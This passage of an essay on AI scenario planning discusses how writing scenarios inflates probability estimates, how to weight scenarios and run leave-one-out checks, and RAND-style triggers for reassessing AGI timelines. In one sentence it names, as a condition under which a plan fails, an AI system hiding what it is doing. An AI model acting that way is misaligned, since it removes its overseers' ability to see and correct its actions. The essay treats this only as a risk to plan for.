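### What scenarios do to judgement

Scenarios can also distort people's probability estimates. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied this in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), using exercises about the futures of countries such as Canada and Japan. When experts thought through more specific versions of what might happen, they tended to give each version too much probability, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 1. The problem was worse among "foxes", who draw on many ideas, than among "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, although the foxes were generally better forecasters.

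An AI expert could make the same mistake. Suppose she gives a take-off by 2030 a 20% probability, and no take-off 80%. A colleague then describes three separate routes to a take-off, and she gives them 12%, 10% and 8%. Each figure seems modest, but they add up to 30%, which brings her total to 110%. If she scales everything down to total 100%, the take-off still gets about 27%, up from 20%. She has learned nothing new about AI, unless one of the routes hadn't occurred to her before.

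So splitting a scenario can favour it twice, by giving it more weight in the count and by making it seem more likely to readers. The AI Futures Project acknowledges a related risk in its own method. People rate an event as more likely if they can easily imagine it, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic, so someone who has spent months writing one future in detail may overestimate its likelihood.

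Scenarios could also help experts avoid calculating odds as if their own view of the world were correct. Experts almost always did this, according to Collins's book review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Suppose a developer's safety chief is 70% sure that alignment is easy. Her plan has a 95% chance of working if she is right and a 20% chance if she is wrong. Its overall chance is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 20%, or about 73%, but she may report 95%. To test the plan against a scenario in which alignment is hard, she has to work out the 20% figure.

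Direct evidence on whether scenario planning improves decisions is limited. *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993) found that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through scenarios, which suggests that they became less overconfident. *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) found in an experiment that scenario planning made management students less sensitive to how a choice was worded. These results are encouraging, but students have less at stake than a minister or a chief executive, and wider ranges aren't necessarily more accurate.

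The evidence for training forecasters is better. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a training module in a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The module took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6 to 11% compared with a control group. The study tested training in probability judgement, so it doesn't show that scenarios work. But it suggests that a planning team could spend an hour on such training before anyone estimates how likely its scenarios are.

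The AI Futures Project believes that writing a scenario clears up more confusion than arguing in the abstract. Researchers could test this by giving the same AI policy to several teams. Half would write scenarios and half ordinary critiques, and outside judges would count the serious flaws each team found. The judges shouldn't be told which method a team used, although they might guess.

### Better ways to report the result

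The simplest improvement is to report how a plan fails instead of its total score. The invented incident plan fails if nobody is in charge of a dangerous model or if a system can hide what it is doing. Merging or splitting scenarios wouldn't change these conditions. A reader could also judge how likely and how serious each failure is, even if the real future resembled none of the five stories. The report would still miss any failure that no scenario brings out.

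A team that wants to keep a score should check whether it depends on a single scenario. In the original counting example, plan A leads plan B by 4 to 3. These are the results of leaving out one scenario at a time:

| Left out | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 or scenario 2 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Scenario 3 or scenario 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Scenario 5 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Plan A loses its lead if either slowdown scenario is removed from the set. The two scenarios are nearly the same, so the lead comes from effectively counting one scenario twice.

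The team should also leave out one worldview at a time. Someone who is sure that progress won't slow would drop both slowdown scenarios, and plan B would then win by 3 to 2. Someone who thinks a take-off is impossible would drop scenario 5 and prefer plan A. The choice between the plans therefore depends largely on how fast one expects progress to be, which the total of 4 to 3 doesn't show.

This check works only for beliefs on which the scenarios differ. In the UK set, every scenario with more capable AI also has high adoption, so the team would have to write a new scenario to see what happens when more capable AI is not widely adopted.

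Stating weights openly is another improvement. Since the five UK scenarios overlap, it makes more sense to put weights on the three trajectories. (Even these leave gaps, for example if AI outperforms most experts but not at virtually all tasks.) Assume that a plan like A fails only in the take-off, and a plan like B only in the slowdown:

| Weights for slowdown, continued progress and take-off | Plan A works | Plan B works |
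|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 20% (each scenario equal) | 80% | 60% |
| 33%, 33%, 33% (each trajectory equal) | 67% | 67% |
| 15%, 45%, 40% (someone who expects fast progress) | 60% | 85% |

Readers can replace these weights with their own. They may mistake 80% for a measured probability, so the team should show several sets of weights and say who might hold each one. If one plan scores best under all of them, the choice of weights matters little.

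### Acting on triggers

A team can also leave the weights unsettled for now and decide what evidence would make it act later. RAND's review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommends that decision-makers set observable triggers for reassessment. For example, it recommends that planners revise assumptions that depend on slow progress if AI systems can complete multi-week software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research.

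The right kind of evidence depends on the policy. RAND's review advises basing security measures on what AI systems have shown they can do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Governments can wait for signs such as job losses before helping displaced workers, but they have to set up benefits and retraining systems in advance because doing so takes years. Support for research should continue however soon people expect AGI.

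In practice, it is hard to tell whether either of the review's example triggers has been met. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tracks the length of task that AI can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A project of two working weeks takes about 80 hours, so METR's measure could not reliably show whether AI had reached the first trigger.

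The second trigger depends on information that outsiders mostly lack. According to RAND's review, developers hold the best data on how much AI contributes to AI research, such as records of who or what wrote the code. Much of the public evidence comes from the developers' own researchers, who have incentives to emphasise AI's contribution. Government planners therefore can't easily tell how close the industry is to 50%. The review suggests that developers share such data with regulators or independent evaluators. It also warns that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities emerged in the late 2020s.

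RAND's review also cautions against automatic "trip wires". AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The review concludes that significant thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people will dispute what they mean, and that the right response depends on the circumstances. It therefore favors continued assessment over committing to particular actions.

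That is sensible, but the same history could support firmer commitments. A milestone is easy to explain away if nobody agreed beforehand what it would mean. Tetlock's experts changed their minds too little when events surprised them. Collins reports that foxes moved about 59% as far as they should have, and hedgehogs about 19%. At those rates, if new evidence should raise an official's estimate of a take-off from 20% to 60%, a fox would stop at about 44% and a hedgehog at about 28%.

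A team could compromise by making the review automatic and leaving the response open. Its members would write down beforehand how much a trigger should change their estimates and what they would probably do. If the trigger fired, they would have to meet within two weeks and either act or publish their reasons for not acting.

The trigger also has to come early enough to leave time for preparation. If hospitals need 18 months to prepare to work without AI, and a take-off like the one in the UK set could arrive in January 2029, hospitals have to start by July 2027. A sign that appears in 2028 would be too late, however clear it was. RAND's review acknowledges that waiting for evidence may be unrealistic if AGI comes in the late 2020s. For slow preparations like these, the team has to decide based on the evidence it already has.
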